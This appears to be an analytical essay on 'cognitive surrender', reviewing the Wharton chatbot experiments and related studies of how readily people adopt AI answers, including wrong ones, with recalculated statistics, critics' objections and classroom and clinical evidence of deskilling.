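Using the CRT to measure thinking assumes that people who give the right answer have reflected and people who give the tempting wrong one haven't. *Tell Us What You Really Think* (Byrd, Joseph and colleagues, 2023) cites evidence against both assumptions from an earlier study, in which people thought aloud while solving the mathematical version of the test. Of the correct responses, 77% started with the correct answer, so there was no wrong intuition to overcome. People had reflected on their first response in 39% of the cases where they gave the tempting wrong answer.

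Byrd and colleagues then tried a version that uses words instead of sums. One question asks what place you would be in if you passed the person in second place in a race. The answer is second, though many people think of first. They tested 99 people on a university campus, about half of whom thought aloud, and another 102 online, all of whom thought aloud. Responses fit the usual interpretation more often than on the mathematical test, but 19–31% still didn't. The Wharton puzzles had numerical answers, so the less reassuring figures for the mathematical test are probably the better guide to them.

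A person who wrote down the chatbot's answer of 10 cents may therefore have given the problem some thought. Byrd and colleagues also found that people who reported having considered the tempting answer at any point were much more likely to give it. A faulty chatbot shows that answer to everyone who asks, including people who might never have thought of it. It could mislead some of them just by suggesting the answer, even if they kept reasoning.

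### How many errors did the chatbot add?

The chatbot's wrong answer is also the one that many people reach by themselves, so counting how often people "followed" it overstates its influence. The published averages from Study 1 allow a rough estimate of how much. For every 100 AI-Faulty trials:

wrong answers followed = 100 × 0.528 × 0.798 ≈ 42

errors with the chatbot available = 100 − 31.5 = 68.5

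errors on 100 Brain-Only trials = 100 − 45.8 = 54.2

additional errors = 68.5 − 54.2 ≈ 14

People followed about 42 wrong answers but made only about 14 more errors than people working alone. The other 28 or so roughly match the errors they would have made anyway. This makes sense because, as Shaw told The Capitol Forum, people working alone on these puzzles generally give either the correct answer or the intuitive one.

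The figure of 14 is the net number of right answers lost. A bad explanation might occasionally have made someone suspicious and led them to a right answer they would otherwise have missed. If so, the chatbot turned more than 14 right answers into wrong ones.

The 14 additional errors per 100 people don't tell us how many people surrendered. Someone who copied 10 cents from the chatbot without thinking, but would have guessed 10 cents alone, surrendered without adding an error. Some of the people who did add errors may have kept thinking and been persuaded by the chatbot's explanation. Because Shaw and Nave randomized the chatbot's answers, the additional errors show that wrong answers changed what people wrote, but not how they did so.

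The average also includes trials when people didn't open the chat. If an unopened chat has no effect, all 14 additional errors come from the 53 trials when people consulted it, and accuracy on those trials fell by about 27 percentage points. The assumption seems reasonable because subtracting the right answers that people took from the chatbot on AI-Accurate trials leaves about 21 right answers on the 46 trials with the chat closed, or about 45%, which is almost the same as for people working alone.

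The people who opened the chat would then have solved about 46% of the puzzles on their own. The faulty chatbot lowered that by 27 points, so they lost about six in ten of the right answers they would have given. This is still a large effect, and it describes the chatbot's influence better than the 80% follow rate does.

### When having a chatbot pays off

The same averages show how reliable a chatbot has to be before people are better off with it. Let *q* be the share of problems on which it is right. Using the Study 1 results:

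accuracy with the chatbot available = 71.0*q* + 31.5(1 − *q*) = 31.5 + 39.5*q*

People working alone got 45.8% right, so the break-even point is

*q* = (45.8 − 31.5) ÷ 39.5 ≈ 0.36

On average, access to the chatbot raises people's scores if it is right more than about 36% of the time. In Study 1 it was set to be right about half the time, which gives an average score of about 51%, higher than people scored without it.

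Someone who copied every reply would need a chatbot at least as accurate as they were alone to do as well as they did without it. The participants could match their own accuracy with a less accurate chatbot because they rejected more of its wrong answers than its right ones.

People who do well alone have less to gain from a chatbot. In Study 3, the chatbot had to be right about 31% of the time for the control group to break even, but 53% of the time for the group that received payment and feedback. That group got 64.2% right without the chatbot and 63.3% with it, so a chatbot that was right half the time didn't help them.

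These calculations assume that people would treat a chatbot the same way however reliable it was, which they might not do for long. The calculations also assume that every error is equally harmful, but a doctor might reasonably refuse a tool that improved diagnoses on average if it occasionally caused a disastrous one.

### When following without checking is reasonable

Participants didn't know that the experimenters had made some of the chatbot's answers wrong. They could judge it only by their past experience with ChatGPT and by what they noticed during the test. Someone who had usually found ChatGPT right about simple sums, and who expected to get half of these puzzles wrong alone, had a good reason to accept the chatbot's answers.

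Philosophers call this epistemic deference, which means accepting a claim on another's authority without working out the reasons oneself. Whether it makes sense to check first depends on how likely an error is and how much trouble the check would be. Checking is worthwhile when

(1 − *q*) × *s* × *V* > *C*

Here *q* is the chance that the chatbot is right, *s* is the chance that a check would find and correct an error, *V* is the value of a right answer, and *C* is the time and effort that checking takes.

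The improvement in Study 3 doesn't show that people had previously been careless, because people who had been deferring to the chatbot for sensible reasons would also have started to check more. A right answer earned $0.20 and a lottery entry. Someone who believed the chatbot was right 90% of the time, and that a check would correct every error, could expect to gain only 2 cents by checking, plus a slightly better chance in the lottery. Someone who knew it was wrong half the time could expect to gain 10 cents. The feedback gave people some information about how often the chatbot was wrong, and the payment made right answers worth more.

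Shaw told The Capitol Forum that participants had to do only "that little bit of verification." This is a fair point about these puzzles, since checking the answers takes almost no effort, just a single addition for the bat-and-ball problem. But a person has to read the problem carefully to know which numbers to add, and that is part of the work participants may have hoped to avoid.

*Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) argues against blind deference and proposes a "total evidence" account, in which a person weighs the AI's output alongside their other evidence. On this view, ChatGPT's good record counts in favour of 10 cents, but finding that this answer gives a total of $1.20 counts decisively against it. Someone who has done that sum and still writes 10 cents is being unreasonable. It is harder to call someone unreasonable if they never did the sum, because the account doesn't by itself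 settle how much evidence a person should look for. The paper does say, however, that weighing the evidence has the advantage of keeping people engaged and helping to preserve their expertise.

Some evidence suggests that people consider what a chatbot is likely to be good at. *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of people searching for information, found that people's prior trust in chatbots and how difficult they thought a question would be for the chatbot both predicted their reliance on it. However, their reliance did not depend on whether the chatbot was accurate or whether they had tools for checking it. They seem to have had reasons for relying on the chatbot, but those reasons were not very accurate.

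Paying people to be accurate doesn't solve the problem either. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports the effect named in its title even when the advice was wrong and accuracy was rewarded. Someone who has no idea of the answer can still reasonably defer to the AI, but deferring hides that they didn't know.

### Willingness to accept advice and ability to judge it

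A person might follow wrong advice because they accept nearly everything, or because they try to be selective but can't tell which answers are wrong. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, separate the two with signal detection theory, a method for distinguishing how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they say yes. The hit rate (HR) is how often people follow correct advice, and the false alarm rate (FAR) is how often they follow incorrect advice. From these come two measures:

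*d′* = *z*(HR) − *z*(FAR)

*c* = −½ [*z*(HR) + *z*(FAR)]

The function *z* converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It gives 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%. A *d′* of 0 means people can't tell good advice from bad, and higher values mean they can tell more easily. A negative *c* means they lean towards accepting advice, whether good or bad, and a positive *c* means they lean towards rejecting it.

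For the two groups in Study 3, the published follow rates give

control: *d′* = *z*(0.876) − *z*(0.800) = 1.155 − 0.842 ≈ 0.3

payment and feedback: *d′* = *z*(0.922) − *z*(0.577) = 1.419 − 0.194 ≈ 1.2

The table uses the same method for all three experiments. Shaw and Nave do not report *d′* or *c*; the values here are calculated from their published average follow rates.

| Condition | Followed when right | Followed when wrong | *d′* | *c* |
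|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 92.7% | 79.8% | 0.6 | −1.1 |
| Study 2, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 0.2 | −0.8 |
| Study 2, 30-second limit | 67.4% | 72.3% | −0.1 | −0.5 |
| Study 3, control | 87.6% | 80.0% | 0.3 | −1.0 |
| Study 3, payment and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 1.2 | −0.8 |

In Study 3, payment and feedback greatly improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones but changed their general willingness to accept advice much less. Under the time limit in Study 2, people showed no ability to tell the two apart. Their measured ability was slightly negative, probably because of chance or timeouts.

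Group averages can hide large differences between people, and these estimates come without margins of error. Because *d′* partly measures how well people solved the puzzles themselves, a higher value doesn't mean they examined the chatbot's reasoning more closely.

Berger and colleagues found nearly the opposite pattern in ten datasets, with tasks ranging from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting fake videos. When the AI disagreed with a person's own judgment, people adopted its correct advice only 34% of the time and rejected its incorrect advice 80% of the time. The same formulas give a *d′* of about 0.4 and a *c* of about 0.6, so these people leaned towards rejecting advice. This appears to conflict with the Wharton finding that participants followed 80% of wrong answers.

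Part of the difference comes from what the researchers counted. Berger and colleagues left out cases in which the person already agreed with the AI. The Wharton follow rates include them, and many people would already have had the chatbot's wrong answer in mind with puzzles like these. A fairer comparison uses the estimate that the faulty chatbot led people to get wrong about six in ten of the puzzles they would otherwise have got right. Berger and colleagues' figure is two in ten, so a large gap remains.

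Several things could explain it. The Wharton participants had chosen to ask for help and didn't have to commit to an answer beforehand. They received a written explanation, whereas most of the advice Berger and colleagues analysed was a simple classification or a probability. None of these requires a new kind of thinking, though any of them could make surrender more likely.

### How researchers could observe the thinking itself

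The simplest improvement would be to ask participants for an answer before the chat opens. This would distinguish people who changed a right answer to match the chatbot's wrong one from people who had the same wrong answer all along. *Thinking Twice* used a version of this design with the bat-and-ball problem and the Monty Hall problem, a puzzle about whether a game-show contestant should switch doors. One group could choose whether to answer alone before getting help from ChatGPT, while another group got help immediately. Recording who skips the first step would also give some indication of who wants to think.

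However, asking people for a first answer may change the behaviour that researchers want to measure. *Thinking Twice* used this request as a nudge to make people reflect. Its ready-made prompts were also meant to help people choose correctly, so the experiment didn't test whether they would follow wrong answers. Comparing people who have AI help with an unaided group avoids this problem, but it gives only averages, so it can't identify who changed their mind.

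Response times could also help show whether people checked the chatbot's answers. Shaw and Nave mention response times in their analysis plan but report no results for them in the main text. If people typically entered the chatbot's answer a second or two after it appeared, they could hardly have checked it, but a long delay would be harder to interpret.

*Is That Clear?* (2026) recorded how long people spent reviewing each of 540 chatbot responses, 360 of which broke a requirement of the task. People could accept a response unchanged or select paragraphs and write what they wanted changed, and the researchers sorted these requests by reason. The requests are more informative than the review times because a request that identifies the actual fault is good evidence that the person noticed it.

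When people can look up an answer, researchers can directly record whether they check it. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) used computer logs to see whether people followed a chatbot's links or searched the internet independently. Logs would have been less useful in the Wharton experiments. The puzzles need no outside information, and online participants were told not to use other aids, so most of the checking would have happened in people's heads.

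The messages people sent to the chatbot are probably the best record of what they were trying to do. Someone who replies "Are you sure?" has at least some doubt about the answer. In comments to Dolan, Shaw advised other researchers to observe what people ask as well as whether they open the chat. The preprint's main text reports how often people opened the chat but not what they typed.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review of how people respond to false answers from chatbots, calls final accuracy "only an indirect proxy for skepticism and verification." It also describes research in which adding explanations led people to ask fewer follow-up questions and rely more on incorrect responses. Removing the Wharton chatbot's explanations for some participants would show how much the explanations contributed to the effect.

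Asking people to justify their answers afterwards would test Shaw and Nave's prediction that surrender leads to shorter justifications. But people can invent good reasons for something they did without thinking. Byrd and colleagues recommend having people think aloud while they work, which made no detectable difference to scores in their campus experiment.

The same method would suit the Wharton puzzles. If a participant read out the chatbot's reply and typed it straight in, that would be much better evidence of surrender than a wrong answer alone. If a participant muttered that a total of $1.20 was too much but typed 10 cents anyway, the answer would need a different explanation. Shaw and Nave have posted their materials on the Open Science Framework, a research-sharing site, so other researchers could run this version.

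## Later experiments and the comparison with trusting a human adviser

A patient who accepts a doctor's diagnosis without understanding the reasons for it adopts a conclusion that someone else worked out. In June 2026, Bergamaschi Ganapini, Chiriatti and two colleagues argued in *Before You Think* that cognitive surrender is no more than this. They accept the results of the Wharton experiments and call the case for surrender rigorous, but they object to the theory that Shaw and Nave built around those results, in which AI is a third system of thought.

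### Three objections

The critics' first objection is that surrender is just epistemic deference, which philosophers have long studied. People defer to doctors and, when they have no time to think, to a colleague who sounds confident. The critics expect trust to predict deference to any authority, so they don't think the Wharton link between trust and surrender reveals anything special about AI. They predict that if a confident person had given the chatbot's answers, participants would probably have followed them about as often and become just as overconfident.

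A patient usually can't check a doctor's diagnosis, whereas the Wharton puzzles were easy to check. That makes deferring to the AI less sensible than deferring to a doctor, but it is still deference, just as it would be if someone copied the answer "10 cents" from a confident classmate.

The second objection is that the theory fits only cases where a person has a question and consults a chatbot. People now receive much AI output without asking for it, including search summaries, ranked results and smartwatch fatigue alerts. The critics prefer the idea of "System 0", meaning AI that selects and arranges information before a person's intuition or deliberation starts. Massimo Chiriatti, one of the four critics, introduced the idea in 2021. They cite an experiment by Lucía Vicente and Helena Matute in which people made simulated medical diagnoses with a biased AI and kept reproducing its bias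 after they lost access to it. Surrender during a consultation doesn't easily explain why the bias persisted afterwards.

This objection applies more to the Wharton experiments than to Tri-System Theory, which also covers recommendation systems and route-finding apps. All three experiments used a chat window that people could open or ignore.

The third objection is to the name "System 3". A person can only surrender to something outside themselves. If AI were a system of the person's own mind, following it would be no more a surrender than following a hunch. Shaw has described it both ways, telling Dolan that System 3 is "external" but also that it brings AI "into the human cognitive architecture."

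System 0 has a similar problem, because the critics treat heavily used AI as an extension of the mind and yet warn that it can work against its user. They reply that something can become part of a person's thinking without originating there, much as a naturalized citizen is fully a citizen but came from elsewhere. A company's goals could then influence a person's thinking from within, which they call "cognitive colonization." Shaw and Nave could likewise say that System 3 takes part in human thinking while remaining foreign to it. The name "System 3" may still mislead, but that objection doesn't affect the evidence that people adopt AI answers.

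### A difference of kind or of degree?

Shaw and Nave had already answered a version of the first objection on their April call with The Capitol Forum. They said that, unlike a human expert, AI is always available, covers every subject and takes almost no effort to use. Shaw said that using AI involved "orders of magnitude less" friction than consulting a doctor or lawyer. Nave said he would choose a human who was always available in the same way, if one existed.

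The critics respond that differences in scale, speed or availability are differences of degree, which don't require a new cognitive system. They seem to be right about what happens on any one occasion. If someone had a friend who knew about every subject and answered the phone at any hour, they could take every question to that friend and stop reasoning as completely as a person with a chatbot could.

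Shaw drew another contrast for Wharton Executive Education, that human experts hedge and AI seldom does. This is a difference in how they word their advice. Some people never hedge, and a developer could make a chatbot that hedges.

A difference of degree can still have large consequences. Few people can call a lawyer about every email, but anyone with a phone can hand dozens of small decisions a day to an AI. If people lose skill by not practising it, as Nave fears, how often they defer matters a great deal. This is a good reason to study how often people defer to AI, and perhaps to have a word for the habit, but it isn't evidence of a third system.

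### An experiment in which AI had more influence than people

The critics cite a set of experiments that is hard to reconcile with their first objection. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed people groups of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether each group looked more sad or more happy on average. Half of the groups were sadder and half were happier, but the first 50 participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers then trained an image-recognition program on those answers, and it exaggerated the slight bias, classifying groups as "more sad" 65% of the time.

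New participants judged each group of faces, saw the program's answer and could then change their own. The answers they gave before seeing the program's gradually became more biased. They answered "more sad" about 50% of the time before working with the program and 61% of the time in the last block of trials. When Glickman and Sharot showed other participants answers from people instead, the bias didn't grow.

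The program's answers were more biased than the people's, which could explain the difference. Glickman and Sharot therefore switched the labels for two further groups. The program's answers had less effect when participants believed a person had given them. Human answers increased the bias when participants believed an AI had given them, though not as much as the program's correctly labelled answers did. Both the answers and participants' beliefs about their source seem to have affected the bias.

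Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues take this as a sign that something other than deference is involved. They count it against the view that AI differs from human advisers only in degree. They attribute that view to Shaw and Nave, although they use it themselves in their first objection. They could avoid the contradiction by saying that people defer to a chatbot in a single consultation but absorb its influence over repeated use. Their prediction about a confident human adviser would still be untested.

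The face experiment isn't good evidence of surrender, either. People judged every group of faces for themselves first, and when the program disagreed, they changed their answer only 33% of the time. Their own judgments shifted because they were learning from the program. Glickman and Sharot point out that such learning can be rational for someone who believes the AI is better at the task.

### Comparing AI with human advisers

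In November 2026, *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested the critics' prediction more directly. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, such as whether a billiard ball or the Earth shrunk to the same size would be smoother. They then discussed five of the questions with "an advisor," for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. The researchers told the adviser which answer to argue for, whether it was right or wrong. On the last question, the adviser always argued against the participant's first answer.

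In their fourth experiment, 263 people received advice from either OpenAI's GPT-5 or another participant, without being told which. After each discussion, they learned the correct answer. Across all discussions, people ended up choosing the adviser's answer 83% of the time with GPT-5 and 65% with a human. When the adviser disagreed with them in the first discussion, the figures were 83% and 50%.

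These results are weaker evidence against the critics than they seem, because the human advisers, unlike doctors, were ordinary participants with no special knowledge. About half the time, they had to argue against the answer they had chosen themselves. Their messages were about a quarter as long as GPT-5's, and they used mathematics in 13% of discussions, compared with 59% for GPT-5. Even when defending the right answer, they made false statements in 35% of discussions, compared with 5% for GPT-5.

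People's beliefs about whether their adviser was an AI made little difference to how often they adopted the adviser's answer. Nearly everyone with GPT-5 recognized it as an AI, but about half of the people with a human adviser also thought they were talking to an AI. On the last question, 51% of those who thought so adopted the human adviser's answer, compared with 47% of those who didn't. GPT-5's advantage may therefore have come mostly from better arguments, not from a greater willingness to believe an AI.

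The choice of human adviser matters too. Fu and Hanaki (2024), in *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers to detect deepfake news?*, asked students to estimate how much of a partly AI-written news article a human had written. The students relied more on advice from both ChatGPT and linguistic experts than on advice from their peers. A chatbot that influences people more than a peer does might not influence them more than an expert does.

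*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) did compare AI with a human expert. In its experiment, 69 people played the City Manager Game as part of a university course. In each round, players forecast a number, such as how many applications a city grant programme would receive, then saw a recommendation and could revise their forecast. The game presented the recommendation as coming from the city's own AI system ("enterprise AI"), a personal AI assistant or a human expert, but Liu and Sinchaisri had written all of the recommendations in advance.

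They measured reliance as a weight *w* between 0 and 1:

final forecast = (1 − *w*) × first forecast + *w* × recommendation

For example, a player who first forecast 400, saw a recommendation of 500 and settled on 455 gave the advice a weight of 0.55.

| Source named in the game | Estimated weight | 95% confidence interval | Average share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise AI | 0.65 | 0.42 to 0.79 | 0.38 |
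| Personal AI | 0.55 | 0.36 to 0.70 | 0.41 |
| Human expert | 0.55 | 0.37 to 0.71 | 0.44 |

The last column shows how far players moved, on average, from their first forecast towards the recommendation, with each player weighted equally. The expert ranks first by a small margin on this measure, and the enterprise AI ranks first on the other. The confidence intervals overlap heavily, and every player saw the sources in the same order, each with a different forecasting task. The game so gives no good evidence that people rely more on AI than on an expert, but it was too small to rule out a sizeable difference.

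The game doesn't reproduce the Wharton pattern. Players still gave their own forecasts considerable weight, and their final forecasts were more accurate on average than their first ones. They had to commit to a forecast before seeing any advice, and that first forecast counted for a quarter of their score, so they had a reason to think first.

Some rounds are also relevant to Shaw and Nave's point about effort, because players could see the personal AI's recommendation only if they typed a code within a few seconds. They obtained it in 51% of rounds with four-character codes and 25% of rounds with ten-character codes. Part of the drop came from players failing to type the code in time, since the share of rounds in which they tried fell less, from 54% to 42%. The longer codes also came later in the game, so players may have lost interest for other reasons. Still, the result fits the idea that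 small obstacles reduce how often people turn to AI.

### An adviser that is always wrong

The first three experiments by Jones and colleagues tested whether people stop following an AI that keeps making mistakes. Every adviser was an AI running on OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and the researchers varied whether it answered the first four questions correctly. The table shows how often people then adopted its answer to the fifth. The first two rows come from separate experiments with 123 and 128 students, and the last two come from a third experiment, in which 203 students had discussions with the AI.

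| Final question | Correct answers shown? | AI had always been right | AI had been right half the time | AI had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One the student was unsure about | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| One the student was unsure about | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| One the student was confidently right about | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| One the student was confidently right about | No | 38% | – | 48% |

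Students who saw the correct answers relied less on an AI that had misled them. Students who didn't see them relied on it about as much as on one that had always been right. (The difference between 38% and 48% could easily be chance.)

In the last two rows, the AI argued for a wrong answer after students had already given the right one with an average confidence of 95%. Without feedback, more than four in ten of them still gave up their correct answer. The Wharton experiments couldn't identify such people because nobody there gave an answer before consulting the chatbot.

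Changing one's mind after a discussion isn't necessarily surrender. Across the four experiments, people asked probing questions in about half of the discussions and openly disagreed with the adviser in about a third. Other students in the third experiment saw only a one-line message from an "LLM Assistant" stating which answer was correct. They adopted its answer to the final question 17% of the time, compared with 42% for those who had a discussion. If people simply accepted whatever the AI said, the one-line message should have worked nearly as well. Shaw and Nave could reply that surrender depends on fluent, confident language, which a single line doesn't provide. But many of the students who had a discussion seem to have been persuaded by bad arguments rather than accepting the answer without thinking.

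Students who were already confident had some protection against bad advice. In signal detection terms, they could tell good advice from bad, though not very well. Jones and colleagues estimate that when a person was 90% confident in their first answer, an AI arguing for the truth had an advantage of about 17 percentage points over one arguing for a falsehood. At 50% confidence, the advantage almost disappeared. People tend to consult chatbots about things they are unsure of, so this protection may be weakest for the questions they usually ask.

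In Shaw's account, people slip from offloading into surrender as they come to trust AI. In these experiments, however, reliance was high from the first discussion and rose little, if at all, when the AI kept being right. It fell mainly when students learned the AI had been wrong. But each participant had only five short discussions, all in one session. Many had presumably used chatbots before, so they may already have gone through Shaw's earlier stages.

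### Giving up "I don't know"

The experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* come closest to the Wharton pattern. Chiara Marcoccia, Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Everyone could decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their language model, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got wrong. Some newer models often got most of them right, so the results don't measure how accurate AI is in general.

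In the first study, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could ask the AI declined 6%. A second study replaced the live model with saved answers because the model had sometimes failed to respond. In that study, the figures were 44% and 3%.

The next three studies added money for some participants, who gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. In the clearest of these, the researchers reminded people of the payments before every question:

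| Condition | Declined to answer | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money | 32% | 28% |
| No AI, money | 41% | 27% |
| AI available, no money | 2% | 11% |
| AI available, money | 8% | 16% |

From these averages, one can work out what the advice cost people who were playing for money. The remaining answers were wrong, which makes 76% with AI and 32% without it:

with AI: (0.16 × 10) − (0.76 × 10) = −6.0 cents per question

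without AI: (0.27 × 10) − (0.32 × 10) = −0.5 cents per question

Someone who answered "I don't know" every time would have lost nothing.

In the last study, the AI's answer appeared automatically, which addresses the critics' complaint about consultation. The effect was just as strong. With no money at stake, people declined to answer 1% of the questions when they saw the AI's answer and 35% when they didn't.

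Marcoccia and colleagues argue that relying on the AI can't have been sensible delegation, because it was usually wrong. But participants had little way of knowing that. A friend who claimed to remember the film might have had the same effect, but none of the five studies included a human adviser.

The loss of correct answers is harder to excuse. In the groups with no money at stake, people got 27.5% of the questions right without AI and 9.2% with it, or about two-thirds fewer. That is close to the estimated loss of six in ten for Wharton participants who opened the chat. The one study that measured confidence also found it much higher with AI when no money was at stake, averaging 76 out of 100 compared with 30 without AI.

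These studies also help separate the effects of payment and feedback, two remedies that Shaw and Nave tested together. Payment alone made people consult the AI somewhat less and answer more accurately, but they still did much worse than people without AI. In the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, feedback without payment cut the share of students who followed the always-wrong AI from 48% to 21%. Feedback may be the stronger remedy, although the tasks were too different for a firm comparison.

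### The state of replication

No other team appears to have published a direct replication of the Wharton experiments, with the same kind of puzzles, a chatbot secretly set to give right or wrong answers, and a group working without the chatbot. Shaw and Nave checked their first experiment with a small online sample. Support from other teams comes from different tasks.

Nave considers lower accuracy combined with higher confidence the signature of surrender, and this pattern appeared clearly in the film studies. Jones and colleagues found something similar on questions that people were unsure about. In their first experiment, average confidence on the final question rose from 21% to 76% after the discussion, while accuracy went from 51% to 47%. But on questions students had confidently answered correctly, the AI's wrong arguments lowered their confidence from 95% to 81%.

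Jones and colleagues also found support for the borderline Wharton result on need for cognition. People who enjoy effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade, but people who rated themselves as knowledgeable about the subject were not.

The best test of the critics' first objection would be to show everyone the same written answers to the puzzles in the Wharton chat window, half of them wrong, and tell some participants that the answers came from ChatGPT and others that they came from a mathematics teacher. If both groups followed the wrong answers equally often, the critics would be right that this is ordinary deference. If participants followed wrong answers more often when told they came from ChatGPT, the wording of the answers couldn't explain the difference.

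## Evidence from classrooms, clinics and surveys

Researchers can count cases of surrender in an experiment because they know which of the AI's answers are wrong, usually having planted the errors themselves. Nobody has that information about a student's homework or a doctor's ordinary working day. Outside the laboratory, researchers can measure how long people take and how well they do without the AI, and they can ask people about their habits. These data cover many more people and much longer periods than the Wharton experiments, but they don't show whether someone thought about a particular AI answer before accepting it.

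### Study time on mathematics problems

The largest set of such data comes from ALEKS, an online platform where more than four million students practise mathematics each year. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3.2 million records of students working on ALEKS problems between 2015 and 2025. Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, the publisher that owns the platform.

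Rismanchian and colleagues compared two kinds of mathematics problem. Word problems, such as those about rates or mixtures, are all text, so a student can paste one into a chatbot and copy back the answer within seconds. Graph problems were much harder to hand to a chatbot because students had to read a plot and move parts of it on the screen. A change that affected all mathematics study, such as a weaker year group or a redesign of the platform, should alter the time students spend on both kinds. The researchers therefore looked at how the gap in time between the two kinds changed after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

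College students' time on word problems fell by about 2.8% per quarter relative to graph problems. Over the eleven quarters after the release, this adds up to

0.972¹¹ ≈ 0.73

or about 27% less time. A word problem that would otherwise have taken 10 minutes took a little over 7.

| Students | Change in time on word problems, relative to graph problems | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Grade 5 | −1.3% | −8.8% to +6.7% |
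| Middle school | −9.0% | −14.9% to −2.9% |
| High school | −31.3% | −37.3% to −25.4% |
| College | −26.9% | −34.2% to −19.0% |

These figures estimate the size of a steadily growing gap at the end of the period. Simply comparing the averages before and after ChatGPT gives smaller declines, of 10% for college students and 14% for high-school students. Before ChatGPT, both groups had been getting slightly slower at word problems relative to graph problems, so the decline doesn't continue an earlier trend.

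To test whether students had simply become quicker at word problems, Rismanchian and colleagues used 12.2 million response times from a placement test that more than 400 American colleges use to assign new students to mathematics courses. Over the same eleven quarters, students' relative time on word problems fell by 11.6% when they took the test unsupervised but didn't change when they were supervised.

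The evidence about learning comes from extra questions that the placement system assigned at random. In supervised tests, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems (odds ratio 0.75, 95% confidence interval 0.56 to 0.98). That would lower a student's chance of answering correctly from 60% to about 53%. In unsupervised tests, the odds rose by 85%.

This part of the study is much smaller than the rest, with 6,698 supervised answers to 66 questions. A simple before-and-after comparison gives an odds ratio of 0.82, which could be due to chance. The study times and test answers also come from different groups of students, so nobody has shown that the students who rushed their practice were the ones who later did badly.

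### Surrender, or copying to finish the homework?

Rismanchian and colleagues call the overall pattern "the population-level indicator of cognitive surrender." They never observed anyone using AI, but the decline in study times is hard to explain without it. The decline began after ChatGPT appeared, affected mainly older students, and was concentrated in problems they could paste into a chatbot. The evidence that this AI use amounted to cognitive surrender is weaker.

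A student with twenty problems due at midnight may copy an AI's answers knowing that they haven't understood them. The student wants to finish the homework and may have no opinion on whether the answers are right. This fits the bare definition of surrender, but it doesn't fit as well with Shaw and Nave's explanation that fluent and confident answers weaken people's doubts. A student who only wants to finish would copy just as readily from a classmate's scribbled notes. In Shaw and Nave's scheme, a student who pastes in the problem without reading it is on autopilot.

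Rismanchian and colleagues partly accept the explanation that students copied answers long before AI. They note that the differences between age groups match earlier research on academic dishonesty, and that AI has made cheating easier without changing the reasons for it. Students taking an unsupervised placement test have a particularly strong reason to cheat, since a low score can mean a longer and more expensive degree.

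Poorer learning doesn't establish cognitive surrender either, because students who copy to save time, students who trust the chatbot's reasoning and students who use it only for the algebra all get less practice. In their tablet experiments, Grinschgl and colleagues found weaker memory after ordinary offloading. Rismanchian and colleagues argue that calculators and search engines did not harm learning to a comparable degree because they left the reasoning to the student, but their data begin in 2015, too late to show what happened when those tools arrived.

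They also argue that only AI use can explain why results fell in supervised tests and rose in unsupervised ones. But the two changes could have different causes. Students who consult a chatbot during a test will get more answers right whatever has happened to their learning, so the rise doesn't show why supervised results fell. The fall might be due to disrupted schooling during the pandemic, for example, if that harmed students' work on word problems more than on graphs. Leaving out the pandemic quarters made little difference to the results, but that doesn't rule out this explanation, because students whose schooling had suffered reached college later.

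AI remains a plausible cause of the poorer learning. Rismanchian and colleagues cite a randomized trial by Bastani and colleagues, in which about 1,000 high-school students practised mathematics with or without GPT-4. Students with unrestricted access did 48% better during practice than students without GPT-4, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without it.

Asking students to predict their scores before a supervised test would help distinguish cognitive surrender from deliberate copying. Students who had copied to save time would likely expect to do badly on the word problems, while those who had mistaken the chatbot's reasoning for their own would likely expect to do well and be surprised by how poorly they did.

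### Endoscopists working without AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the large bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can analyse the video and mark suspicious spots on the screen. Four Polish centres introduced this software in late 2021 and switched it on or off according to the date, so the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others.

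Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. The 19 doctors were very experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex.

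Budzyń and colleagues suspect that regular use of AI leaves doctors less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. This resembles Shaw and Nave's definition of cognitive surrender, which includes handing over effort and responsibility. The study recorded what doctors found, but not where they looked or how they treated the software's markings. The AI was off on the days the study compared, so doctors had no AI answer to adopt, and any surrender must have happened on days when the AI was on.

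Surrender could lead to lost skill, because a doctor who leaves the searching to the software gets less practice at it. Ordinary offloading could have the same effect. A driver who checks every satnav instruction against the road may still forget how to plan a route from a map. A doctor could also surrender without losing any skill, if they go back to searching properly as soon as the software is off.

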